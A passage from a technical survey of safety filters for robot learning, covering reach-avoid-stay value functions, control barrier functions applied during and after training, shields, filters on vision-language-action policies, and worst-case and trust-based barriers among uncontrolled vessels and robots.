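A value function accounts for the whole path around an obstacle, whereas a projection with a hand-made barrier uses only the barrier's slope at the current position. So and colleagues computed their value function on a grid with four coordinates, but a walking robot has dozens. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) learns value functions for such robots and uses them as barriers in a projection. It restricts the specification to one pattern, called strict reach-avoid-stay, in which the robot must reach a target without failing on the way and never leave it after first entering.

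The braking cart shows the difference between an ordinary reach-avoid-stay task and a strict one. Suppose its target is the stretch from 8 to 9, with the wall still at 10 and braking limited to 1 m/s². If the cart enters at 1.5 m/s, it needs 1.125 m to stop, so it overshoots the target and halts at 9.125, short of the wall. It can then reverse back into the target. This satisfies the ordinary task but not the strict one, which limits the entry speed to √2 ≈ 1.4 m/s.

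The construction has two stages. Let g be the safety margin, which is negative in a failure, and ℓ the target margin, which is non-negative inside the target. The first stage takes the smaller of g and ℓ as the margin at each moment and computes a "stay" value V_S, the largest margin the robot can maintain forever against the worst disturbance. In the cart example, V_S is non-negative in the states inside the target from which the cart can stop in time.

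The second stage computes a "reach" value V_R. Its target is the set where V_S ≥ 0, and its safety margin is

g_R = min(g, max(−ℓ, V_S)).

Outside the target, −ℓ is positive, so only a failure makes g_R negative. Inside the target, −ℓ no longer keeps g_R from being negative, so g_R is also negative wherever the robot cannot stay in the target. Entering the target too fast therefore counts as a failure, like hitting the wall.

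At each step the filter chooses the action u closest to the policy's proposal for which

Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x)) for every disturbance d within the assumed limits.

The filter uses the reach functions until the robot is in a state where it can stay, and the stay functions from then on. The function β is increasing, and β(V) never exceeds V. With β(V) = (1 − γ)V and γ < 1, the filter's condition is again the discrete barrier condition. The filter needs no equation for the robot's motion because Q already includes the effect of each action.

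Oh and colleagues prove that with exact values, the condition always has a solution and the task stays achievable from almost every state in which it was achievable at the start. If the robot reaches a state in which it can stay, it has satisfied the specification and will never leave the target. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches such a state. For example, a cart that stands still at x = 0 meets the condition at every step, as did the system that stayed in state 0.

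In practice the values are neural networks, which Oh and colleagues train by adversarial reinforcement learning. One network estimates Q, a second learns the action that maximises it, and a third takes that action as input and learns the disturbance that does the most harm. They train the stay networks first, then freeze them while training the reach networks. They note that the guarantees don't automatically hold for learned values.

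They compared three filters, each in 1,000 simulated car races and 1,000 simulated jumps by a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot:

| What the filter enforces | Races without a collision | Overtakes per race | Jumps without a failure | Robot crossed the gap | Crossed, landed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 98.2% | 1.00 | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Avoid failure and reach the target | 56.8% | 3.59 | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
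| Strict reach-avoid-stay | 98.0% | 9.63 | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

In the races, the target was a lead of one car length, and an overtake counted only if the car kept its lead for five seconds. A new opponent then appeared ahead. The safety-only filter usually left the car stuck behind a slower opponent. The filter that also enforced reaching the target got the car in front but did not protect the lead, and the car often collided or fell behind again. The car completed two laps fastest with the strict filter, averaging 97 seconds, compared with 111 and 116 for the other two filters.

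The uncontrolled opponent was predictable because it always drove with the same planning algorithm, and Oh and colleagues assumed no disturbance in this test. The filter therefore treated the opponent's driving as part of the fixed dynamics, so the results provide little evidence of how it would handle a driver who behaves differently.

The jumping test did include an adversary, a trained disturbance policy that pushed the robot's body with up to 30 newtons, at any point and in any direction, while the robot tried to cross a 25 cm gap. The task policy only walked towards the far side. The filter turned this walk into a crouch, a jump and a landing by changing the target positions of the 12 joints. With the strict filter, the robot failed in 131 of the 1,000 runs and completed the task in all the others. The avoid-only filter was about as safe but almost never finished the task. Oh and colleagues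 also ran the strict filter on a real Go2, which jumped the gap, landed and stayed upright, but they give no success rate for the hardware.

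## A humanoid robot trained with a filter

In the channel experiment, agents that had trained without a filter did worse once Li and Belta switched one on. A policy that trains with a filter can instead come to depend on it. Yang and colleagues studied this problem in October 2025 with CBF-RL, a training method they tested on a humanoid robot. They wanted the robot to stay safe after they removed the filter, because a humanoid's estimates of its own state are noisy and its onboard computer has little time for extra computation at each step.

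### Correcting and penalising

During training, the policy proposes a velocity v, the one-line projection formula corrects it, and the simulated robot carries out the corrected velocity v_safe. The reward includes an extra term that depends on the proposal:

min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

Both parts of the penalty are zero if the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. If the robot on the line is at x = 8, with the wall at 10 and α = 1, the filter's limit is 2. With σ = 0.5, a proposal of 3 then gets a penalty of 1 from the first part and 0.98 from the second, and a proposal of 5 gets 3 and 1. The first part grows in proportion to the violation, while the second never exceeds 1. In their navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiply the sum by 100, whereas a step at full speed towards the goal adds 20 to the reward.

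They write their barriers by hand, without temporal logic. One barrier is the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, and another is the distance from the swinging foot to the front of the next stair. The findings still matter for temporal-logic filters, because a projection depends only on the value and slope of h. But a barrier that comes from an automaton changes whenever the automaton changes state, so the policy needs that state as an input to learn which proposed actions the filter will correct. The kitchen robots' policies had this input, but the recharging robot's policy lacked the equivalent, which is the time remaining.

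### Many proposals, one action

The penalty matters because projection can turn different proposals into the same velocity. At x = 8, the filter changes proposals of 3, 5 and 50 to 2, so the robot ends up in the same place with the same task reward each time.

Suppose a robot that drives at velocity u there earns a return of −(u − 1)², so the best velocity is 1. The filter caps the velocity at 2, so a proposal k earns −(min(k, 2) − 1)². At k = 1.5 the slope of this return is −1, and a gradient-based learner lowers its proposal. Above k = 2 the return is constant, so a learner at k = 3 gets a gradient of zero and stays there, although a proposal of 1 would earn more.

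Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this effect action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. In more than one dimension, projection removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary, so a policy can still learn to move along the boundary. At a corner where two constraints meet, projection can remove the gradient in both directions.

Random exploration helps if the proposals vary enough. If they vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% fall below 2, and the learner can discover that these earn more reward. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically none fall below 2.

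Penalizing corrections restores the slope. If the penalty for correcting a proposal k to 2 is (k − 2)², a proposal of 3 gets a total reward of −2 and one of 2.5 gets −1.25, so the learner moves towards 2. The squared penalty flattens near the limit, and a policy that doesn't vary its proposals can stall there. The first part of Yang and colleagues' term keeps the same slope however small the violation is, so it pushes the proposal all the way to the limit.

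### What the learner records

A designer also has to decide which action goes into the training data. Li and Belta stored the proposed action, and Yüksel and colleagues stored the executed one. Each choice suits that team's algorithm.

Li and Belta used PPO, which raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. This works only if the data record the action that the policy drew. Suppose the proposals centre on 3, but the data record the corrected value, 2. After a disappointing result, the algorithm makes 2 less likely, which moves the centre further above the limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) show that simple corrections keep such policy gradients unbiased. For policies that draw random actions, the learner can combine the result of the executed action with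 the probability of the proposed one. They also show that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action, but that a simple alternative solves the problem.

Yüksel and colleagues used SAC, which trains a critic, a network that estimates the return of an action in a given state. If the critic is trained on proposed actions, it learns the flat curve. Training it on executed actions instead lets it learn the effect of each velocity, but it then has no data above 2 at x = 8, so its estimates there are unreliable. Its training targets must also use corrected actions for the next step, or they will include moves that the filter never allows. It also can't learn how a penalty depends on the proposal, because a recorded velocity of 2 may have started as a proposal of 2, 3 or 5.

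Markgraf and colleagues compare two complete designs. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the critic learns from the actions the policy proposes. The other makes the filter the last layer of the policy, as in *BarrierNet*. In this second design, the critic learns from executed actions, and training also computes gradients through the projection rather than only storing the executed action.

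The best attainable return is provably the same in both designs if the permitted actions form a convex set. For algorithms such as A2C, which draw random actions and estimate the value of states rather than of actions, even the individual updates are identical. The designs differ for deterministic policies. When a proposed action lies outside the permitted set, the gradient through the projection is always zero in the direction across the boundary, just as min(k, 2) has zero slope when k is above 2. A critic that learns from the proposed actions is completely flat in that direction only if it is perfect, and its errors can leave a useful slope.

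Experiments by Markgraf and colleagues support this. They trained policies to balance a pendulum and a quadrotor, steer a point around obstacles, and heat a building cheaply, with seven training runs per setting. With TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the built-in filter did slightly better. Two remedies helped the built-in design. One adds the squared correction to the policy's training loss, and the other trains a second critic on proposals to predict future penalties. On each task, at least one of these remedies matched or beat the environment design with a penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

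A penalty also changes what the policy optimises. With A2C, the penalty greatly improved results on both balancing tasks, where the best actions are usually well inside the permitted set. It slightly worsened results on the steering task, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles.

### With the filter left on

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not lower the return a policy can reach, contrary to what many researchers expect. The theorem applies to a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. An action counts as safe if every state it might lead to is in the largest set of states where the robot can stay forever without failing.

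With such a filter, the robot never fails during training, and algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge. If the policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of that of the best policy that never fails. The key step in the proof is that the filter maps the set of all actions the policy can propose exactly onto the set of safe actions, so in every state the best result over all proposed actions equals the best result over all safe actions.

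The theorem assumes that every run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the reward and the filter do not change over time. A temporal-logic filter counts as unchanging only if the state includes the automaton state and the remaining time. The safe set also has to allow for everything an uncontrolled agent might do. The theorem covers the final result of training but not how long training takes.

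Barrier filters are usually not perfect in this sense. Suppose the robot on the line can stop instantly, has a top speed of 3 m/s, and wants to get from x = 8 to within 10 cm of the wall. At top speed this takes 0.63 seconds. Under the barrier condition it takes 3 seconds with α = 1, because the filter slows the robot long before it has to stop, and 0.68 seconds with α = 10. The same proof shows that training can find the best policy among those the filter permits, so any loss in performance comes from the barrier condition being stricter than safety requires, not from learning with a filter.

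In their experiments, Oh and colleagues used reachability-based filters rather than CBFs. These filters override actions instead of projecting them. A simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive fast around a circle between walls in the other. One filter checked a learned safety value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop within 100 steps.

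The filter with the simulated stop had no violations in five training runs per task. The filter with the learned value had some, but fewer than plain SAC, which ended an episode after a violation, or constrained policy optimisation. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the returns of these two baselines, and the simulated stop also sped up learning on the circle task. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. Training the safety policy took another 2 million simulated steps, 20 times the budget of the goal task.

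### With the filter taken off

The theorem requires the filter to remain at deployment, because an optimal policy in the filtered environment may propose unsafe actions that the filter always corrects. Yang and colleagues measured what happens when the filter is gone. They trained four policies for a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in the plane without hitting obstacles or walls, and tested each in 1,000 random layouts:

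| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse when the filter was removed than the policy trained without one. The filter had avoided obstacles for it during training, so training did little to teach the policy to avoid them itself. If the filter stays on, the penalty makes almost no difference, which fits the theorem.

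Without the filter at test time, the penalty accounts for most of the improvement. The difference between 91.9% and 92.7% is within the sampling error of 1,000 tests. Adding the filter during training also prevented violations in training and made the policy less sensitive to disturbances. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's velocity, with a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed, the policy trained with both the penalty and the filter succeeded in 91.7% of tests without the filter, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

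Even for the policy trained with both, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. That increase is serious if the rule comes from a temporal-logic specification, where one violation can put the automaton in the trap state, so a designer who needs a guarantee has to keep the filter.

The humanoid was a Unitree G1. Its policy set target positions for 12 leg joints 50 times a second. The policy was trained in simulation and ran on the real robot without further training. The obstacle barrier treats the robot as a point that can reach any velocity instantly, and Yang and colleagues' proof covers only that point, not the walking robot.

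With no filter running, the robot steered around obstacles located with a camera, even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed outdoor concrete stairs and stairs made from wooden pallets without using the camera to see the steps. On indoor stairs with 30 cm risers, the policy trained with CBF-RL succeeded, while a policy trained without it caught its feet and stumbled. The reward for stair climbing also included a foot-clearance target that adapted to the next stair and a penalty for forces on the swinging foot, so the barrier terms may not explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues don't report how many hardware trials they ran, so these runs show that the robot can do these things but not how reliably.

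### Filters on pretrained policies

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. They learn mostly by imitating demonstrations, and retraining them is expensive, so several groups have added filters only at deployment.

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a filter called AEGIS to π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, depth cameras locate it, and a barrier keeps an ellipsoid around the gripper from overlapping an ellipsoid around the object. The team tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, their benchmark of 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects as obstacles. The filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 82.9% to 31.1%. It also raised the success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered robot often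 knocked over obstacles, which then blocked its view of the target.

On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues write that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones, where the policy behaves erratically. The remaining collisions came mainly from errors in identifying or measuring the obstacle, and sometimes from parts of the arm that the barrier did not cover.

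Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and any object it holds. They build a map of occupied space from sensor data and solve Poisson's equation on it, which gives a smooth function that is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive in free space. This function serves as the barrier at sample points all over the arm. They also reran AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, with the correct obstacle supplied and revised rules for counting collisions and successes:

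| Filter on π0.5 | Episodes with a collision | Success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 27.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA | 8.8% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but it completed fewer tasks. In the tasks that varied the target object, its success rate was 39.0%, below the unfiltered policy's 49.5%. Some attempts failed because the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching, and others because the robot needed a long detour that the policy did not plan. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of the barrier, the collision rate rose to 23.3%. They also ran the filter on a real Franka arm, which moved a banana to a bowl through clutter without a collision, although its demonstrations contained no obstacles.

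Neither filter takes its constraints from temporal logic, although picking up an object requires the kind of switch that an automaton handles, because the robot must first avoid the object and later touch it. Wilkinson and colleagues handle this by removing from the map the objects named in the task. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the policy's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of the image, to find the object the robot is approaching, and treats all others as obstacles. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a filter that accepts constraints in ordinary language.

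Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use STL in *Logic-VLA*, but they give the formula to the policy as an input and have no filter to correct proposed actions that would violate it. They first train π0.5 on demonstrations that satisfy the formulas, then on pairs of flights in which one satisfies the formula and the other violates it. In simulated quadcopter flights, this raised the share that satisfied the formula by 25 to 41 percentage points and lowered success on the original instruction by at most 1.8 points.

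## Vessels that assume the worst of other vessels

The most cautious way to deal with uncontrolled agents is to allow only actions that stay safe whatever those agents do. For systems with finitely many states, computer scientists knew how to do this exactly before Li and Belta combined temporal logic with barrier functions.

### Shields as games

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a filter for a learning agent, called a shield, by solving a game. Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The agent learns to save energy, while the shield keeps the tank from overflowing or running dry.

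The designer writes these rules as an LTL safety formula and supplies a coarse finite model of the tank. Pairing the formula's automaton with the model gives a game with 602 positions. In each round, the environment picks the next observation, such as a new water level, and the controller then opens or closes the valve. The controller loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state.

To solve such a game, an algorithm starts with all positions outside the error state. It repeatedly deletes positions from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set, until no such positions are left. The remaining positions form the winning region. From each of them, the controller has at least one action that keeps the game in the region whatever the environment does. The shield permits all such actions and blocks the rest.

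In the tank, the shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. An open valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, and that it blocks an action only if some behaviour allowed by the model could then lead to a violation. If the real tank behaves in a way the model excludes, the guarantee no longer applies.

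Unlike a barrier function, the algorithm has to list every state, which is impractical for most continuous systems. If two boats each have two coordinates and a heading, and each variable can take 100 values, there are 10¹² states. That number is then multiplied by the number of states in the automaton.

In return, the designer gives up the winning region. Solving the game shows how early the controller must act, whereas with a barrier the designer has to find a function h whose safe set the robot can stay inside. If h is poorly chosen, the program becomes infeasible at some point. The barrier condition also blocks some safe actions. A barrier on a distance has no memory, so a rule like the valve's three seconds would also need an automaton or a timer.

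### The worst velocity

Suppose h depends on the robot's position x and another agent's position y, with velocities u and w. Then

ḣ = ∇_x h·u + ∇_y h·w,

and the filter chooses only u. If w always lies in a known set W, the filter can enforce

∇_x h·u + min ∇_y h·w ≥ −α(h),

where the minimum is over all w in W. The true w can only make the left side larger, so an action that meets this condition meets the ordinary one whatever the other agent does. The minimum doesn't contain u. The filter can compute it first and insert it as a number, and the program remains quadratic. If W contains every velocity up to a top speed v, the minimum is −v‖∇_y h‖.

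Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, developed this condition for groups in which some agents try to break the safety rule. Linear inequalities limit each agent's inputs, so a linear program can find the worst input. Their version allows for robots that take measurements at different times and hold each action until the next measurement. The robots must know which agents are adversaries, but they can treat every unknown agent as an adversary because the bound covers all behaviour within the input limits. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) extends such guarantees to barriers in matrix form.

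For example, a robot with a top speed of 1 must stay at least 1 away from another agent. Let d be their distance, h = d² − 1 and α = 1. In the worst case the agent heads straight for the robot at its top speed v. If the robot retreats at speed r, the distance changes at the rate r − v, and the condition is

2d(r − v) ≥ −(d² − 1), or r ≥ v − (d² − 1)/(2d).

| Distance | Retreat speed needed if v = 1.5 | Retreat speed needed if v = 0.8 |
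|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | None; may approach at 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Against the faster agent, the robot has to retreat at 0.17 or more when the distance is 3. At a distance of 1.5, it would need to retreat at 1.08, which it cannot reach, and the program has no solution at any distance below about 1.62. A larger α doesn't solve this, because the term with α is zero at the boundary and the robot needs a speed of 1.5 there whatever α is.

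The filter can even let the faster agent break the safe distance sooner. Suppose the robot's policy proposes to stand still while the agent attacks from a distance of 3. The filter makes the robot retreat only as fast as it has to, and the agent breaks the safe distance after about 2.8 time units. If the robot had fled at full speed from the start, this would have taken 4 time units.

Against the slower agent, the required speed never exceeds 0.8 while the robot is in the safe set, so the robot can always meet the requirement in open space. In general, if an agent may do anything, a robot that moves like this one can guarantee its distance from the agent only if it is at least as fast. The recharging robot also needed to be faster than its targets to catch them.

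With several agents, even a faster robot may be unable to satisfy every constraint. If two of the slower agents stand on opposite sides of the robot at a distance of 2, each constraint requires the robot to retreat from one agent at 0.05, which means moving toward the other. Moving sideways doesn't help, because only the speed along the line between the robot and each agent affects the condition. The program is infeasible even though the robot could easily meet either constraint alone.

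### Four boats crossing a circle

*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst-case condition to uncrewed surface vessels. Each vessel runs its own filter, with one constraint for every other vessel nearby. The vessels don't share their plans or commands, so the filter can also handle boats with human drivers.

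The barrier is the squared distance between two vessels minus the square of a safety radius, usually 15 m. As in the channel experiment, the filter controls a reference point ahead of the vessel, here by 2 m, so that steering affects the distance. The method rests on three assumptions:

- The vessel knows the position and heading of every other vessel.
- It knows their top speeds and turning speeds, or overestimates them.
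- It can move its own reference point at least as fast as the others can move theirs.

The third assumption is hard to meet. Paine and colleagues note that it holds at every heading if turning alone can move the reference point as fast as the engine can. A vessel that does 2 m/s, with its reference point 2 m ahead, would have to turn at 57° per second. In the tests, the vessels turned less well at low thrust, but each filter modelled its neighbours as able to turn on the spot. With two identical vessels, each filter could therefore model the other vessel as more agile than its own.

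The filter also assumes that a vessel can change speed instantly, because it has no information about the other vessels' dynamics. A real vessel has momentum, like the braking cart, and is pushed by currents. When the program becomes infeasible, the filter adds slack to the constraints responsible, and the vessel satisfies them as closely as it can.

In the simulated test, vessels started around a 64 m circle and all crossed to the opposite side at once. They had random speeds between 1 and 2 m/s, and each met up to three others at a time. The comparison method was a controller based on COLREGS, the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, which specify manoeuvres for meeting one vessel but not several at once. Each set-up went through 100,000 encounters:

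| Set-up | Closer than 10 m | Closer than 3 m (collision) | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLREGS only | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
| Barrier only | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

The barrier eliminated collisions, but the vessels did not always stay in the safe set. If two vessels' reference points are 15 m apart, their pivot points are at least 11 m apart, so a pair whose pivot points came within 10 m broke the barrier. The wide radius, rather than forward invariance, prevented collisions in these 174 encounters. Every simulated vessel used the same avoidance method and none tried to hit another, so the simulations did not include the worst case that the filter was designed for.

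Combining the two methods worked best because the COLREGS controller acted earlier than the barrier. It slowed vessels down to let others pass, so vessels rarely needed the barrier's large detours.

On the water, three uncrewed vessels of different sizes crossed the circle with a small boat driven by a person. The driver deliberately broke the COLREGS at times and went as straight as possible to the other side. The vessels completed several rounds in about an hour without a collision, although the largest made several sharp turns when it used the barrier alone. This test was milder than the worst case because the driver ignored the other vessels rather than chasing them.

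Paine and colleagues have also used the filter on groups of vessels running learned behaviours. They report that the people supervising these trials felt less stress, but give no collision figures.

### Filters that share the work

If every vessel in a fleet runs a worst-case filter, each one guards against moves that the others will never make. A central filter could avoid this by choosing all the actions together, but the vessels would then have to coordinate at every step.

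Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, study how to split a central safety filter among agents. Their barrier is a threshold minus a value function, which estimates the future cost of unsafe states under a safe policy learned by reinforcement learning. All agents know the full state, but each chooses its action without knowing the others'. In the distributed version, an agent requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst combination of the others' actions.

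If one agent can find such an action, the whole team meets the condition at that step, whatever the others do. But there may be no such action for any agent, even when the central problem has a solution. In the worked example, a central filter could stop both agents at a distance of 1.5. A separate filter on the slower agent has no solution there, because the agent would need to retreat at 1.08 and its top speed is 1. The faster agent can still keep the pair safe, since it only needs to retreat at 0.58 even if the slower agent approaches at full speed.

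An agent that can't solve its worst-case problem switches to an action close to the safe policy. Lederer and colleagues prove that the team satisfies the condition if at least one agent solved its problem or if all of them switched. The fallback therefore suits a team whose agents all run the same software, but it gives no guarantee when an outside agent won't switch.

The filter is "risk-sensitive" because it replaces the expected next value of h with

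−(1/β) ln E[e^(−βh)],

which gives more weight to bad outcomes as β grows. If h will be 1 with a probability of 90% and −1 otherwise, its mean is 0.8. The formula gives 0.51 for β = 1 and −0.54 for β = 5, so a high β would make the filter reject this action.

In simulations with two to four agents on a line, a higher β reduced the number of violations. It barely affected task performance with two or three agents, but increased tracking error with four. The paper's guarantee does not apply to these experiments, because its bound on the probability of a violation needs a positive margin ε. The experiments set ε to zero, which makes the bound 100% over two or more steps. The filter also estimated each expectation from five samples, which would miss the bad outcome in the example 59% of the time.

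Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, include an agent nobody controls. Each controllable robot uses its neighbours' information to estimate the positions of the robots it cannot observe directly. It subtracts an adjustable amount from the barrier so the corrected value is always below the true one. If one robot keeps its corrected value non-negative, the shared rule holds even if the other robots do not comply.

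This removes the need to know how fast the uncontrolled agent can move, but the quadratic program doesn't limit the robot's own input. The proof therefore doesn't show that a real robot is fast enough. The only simulation used four robots with the same top speed. Three of them avoided obstacles and each other, and one of those three also had to stay within 1.25 m of the uncontrolled fourth.

### Trusting those who behave well

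Worst-case filters treat even a ferry on its usual route as hostile. Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022), in *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, instead adjust the robot's caution to how another agent behaves. They distinguish three kinds of agent. A cooperative agent always acts so that the barrier condition can hold, an uncooperative one pursues its own task and ignores the robot, and an adversarial one tries to collide. The driver in the boat trial was uncooperative by these definitions.

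The robot computes how badly the other agent could move before the filter's program would become infeasible, and compares this with how the agent actually moves. Trust rises if the margin is wide, and also if the agent seems to turn away from its own goal to make room. If that goal is unknown, the robot can start by assuming that the agent is heading for the robot. The trust score then gradually raises or lowers α, which sets how quickly the robot may approach.

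The filter also considers only velocities close to the last one it observed. In the simulations, it assumed that an agent's velocity changes by at most 10% per 0.05-second step. For example, if an agent at a distance of 3 from the robot moves sideways at 1.5, it could approach the robot at no more than 0.15 in the next step. The robot may then approach the agent at up to 0.12 with α = 0.2, or up to 0.92 with α = 0.8. If the filter allowed for every velocity up to 1.5, the robot would have to retreat in both cases.

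In one simulation, three robots had to reach their goals while an adversary chased one of them and two uncooperative agents crossed their paths. With adjustable α, all three arrived without colliding. With α fixed at 0.8, the robots strayed from their paths and did not reach their goals. The published trust threshold of 1 would make positive trust impossible, but the plots show positive trust, so the simulation presumably used a lower value.

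The proof assumes the robot's speed is unlimited. Parwana and colleagues acknowledge that a robot surrounded by adversaries would keep raising α until a collision became unavoidable. If the robot's speed is limited, trusting even a single agent is risky. In the worked example, an agent with a top speed of 1.5 could behave well until the robot let it come within 1.62, then attack when the robot could no longer escape.

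### A robot arm and a moving hazard

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS, the filter for vision-language-action models, to handle moving objects. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and another surrounds the hazard. A camera tracks the hazard and updates the position of its ellipsoid every five control steps, or about every quarter of a second.

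The constraint includes no hazard velocity, either measured or worst-case, so the filter treats the hazard as stationary between updates. In the simulations, hazards moved at 50 mm/s, so they travelled about 12 mm between updates. With the filter's α of 10, leaving out the velocity would let an approaching hazard overlap the protected region by about another 5 mm. Both errors are small compared with the tracking error of almost 50 mm. For a hand moving at 1 m/s, they would grow to 250 and 100 mm.

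When the program is infeasible, the robot executes the policy's original action. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore present the reduction in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

The simulated test used the policy π0.5 and six patterns of hazard motion, including a stationary hazard, with 624 episodes each. An episode counted as a collision if the hazard was displaced by more than 1 mm from its expected position. The filter reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. It also raised the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision from 29.4% to 50.4%. When the hazard moved 300 mm away, tracking it reduced the collision rate to 22.4%, from 30.3% when the filter used only its starting position. Even when the filter was given the hazard's exact shape and motion, the rate was 18.4%, so better perception alone would not eliminate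 collisions.

In tests with a real SO-101 arm, a person moved the hazard by hand. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed its task in 11 episodes with the filter and in 13 without it.

### Caution and blocked tasks

A worst-case filter can make a task impossible even if no other vessel interferes. Suppose the robot in the worked example has to stop 1.5 from a moored boat whose top speed is 0.8. The safe distance is only 1, but at 1.5 the filter makes the robot back away at 0.38. The robot can hold its position only at 2.08 or more, so it never reaches its goal.

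A higher α reduces the problem. With α = 10, the robot can hold its position at 1.08. This is safe for a robot that can change its velocity instantly, but a vessel with momentum needs the earlier warning that a lower α gives. A large safety radius also makes the extra distance less noticeable. With a radius of 15 m and α = 1, a vessel can hold its position about 17 m from a neighbour moving at 2 m/s, ignoring what the neighbour gains by turning.

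The drawback in the tests was that vessels using only the barrier took 25% longer routes and the robot arm left some tasks unfinished. With stationary hazards and a version of the filter without tracking, the arm avoided the hazard but failed its task in 21.9% of episodes, up from 1.5%.

Of the methods in this section, only the shields take their rules from temporal logic:

| Method | What others may do | If no action meets the constraints | Rules |
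|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Anything in the finite model | Cannot happen if the model is right | LTL safety formulas |
| Paine and colleagues | Any motion within known limits | Slack | Collision avoidance |
| Lederer and colleagues | Any action | Stay near a safe policy | A fixed safe set |
| Peng and colleagues | Motion within unknown limits | Not covered | Collision avoidance, staying close |
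| Parwana and colleagues | Motion similar to that just observed | Not covered | Collision avoidance |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Nothing between updates | Unfiltered action | Keeping the arm off one object |

A designer could add a worst-case barrier to an automaton-based filter, for example to keep the kitchen robot's gripper away from a customer's moving hand, but the barrier would not help with non-actionable predicates. The recharging filter of Yüksel and colleagues already combines speed bounds with an STL task, but its moving agents are targets to visit, not obstacles.

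Tasks that require progress are harder. Suppose a vessel must eventually cross a shipping lane, but only after a ferry has passed. In the worst case the ferry waits in the lane forever, so no strategy can guarantee the crossing. Shields avoid this by enforcing only safety formulas, which the vessel can satisfy by waiting. To guarantee the crossing, the designer has to assume more about the ferry than its top speed, for example that it leaves the lane within ten minutes.

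## Robots among agents whose movements are predicted from data

Records of earlier ferries can justify an assumption about how long the next one will block the shipping lane. If nearly all the earlier ferries cleared the lane within ten minutes, the vessel can plan on the next one doing the same, and the designer can state the probability that it will take longer.

*Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to STL tasks that involve uncontrolled agents. The method plans the robot's motion by optimisation, without a barrier function or a reinforcement-learning policy. It is relevant here because it attaches a probability to satisfying a whole specification, and because other teams have used similar predictions in safety filters.

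### From recorded errors to a bound

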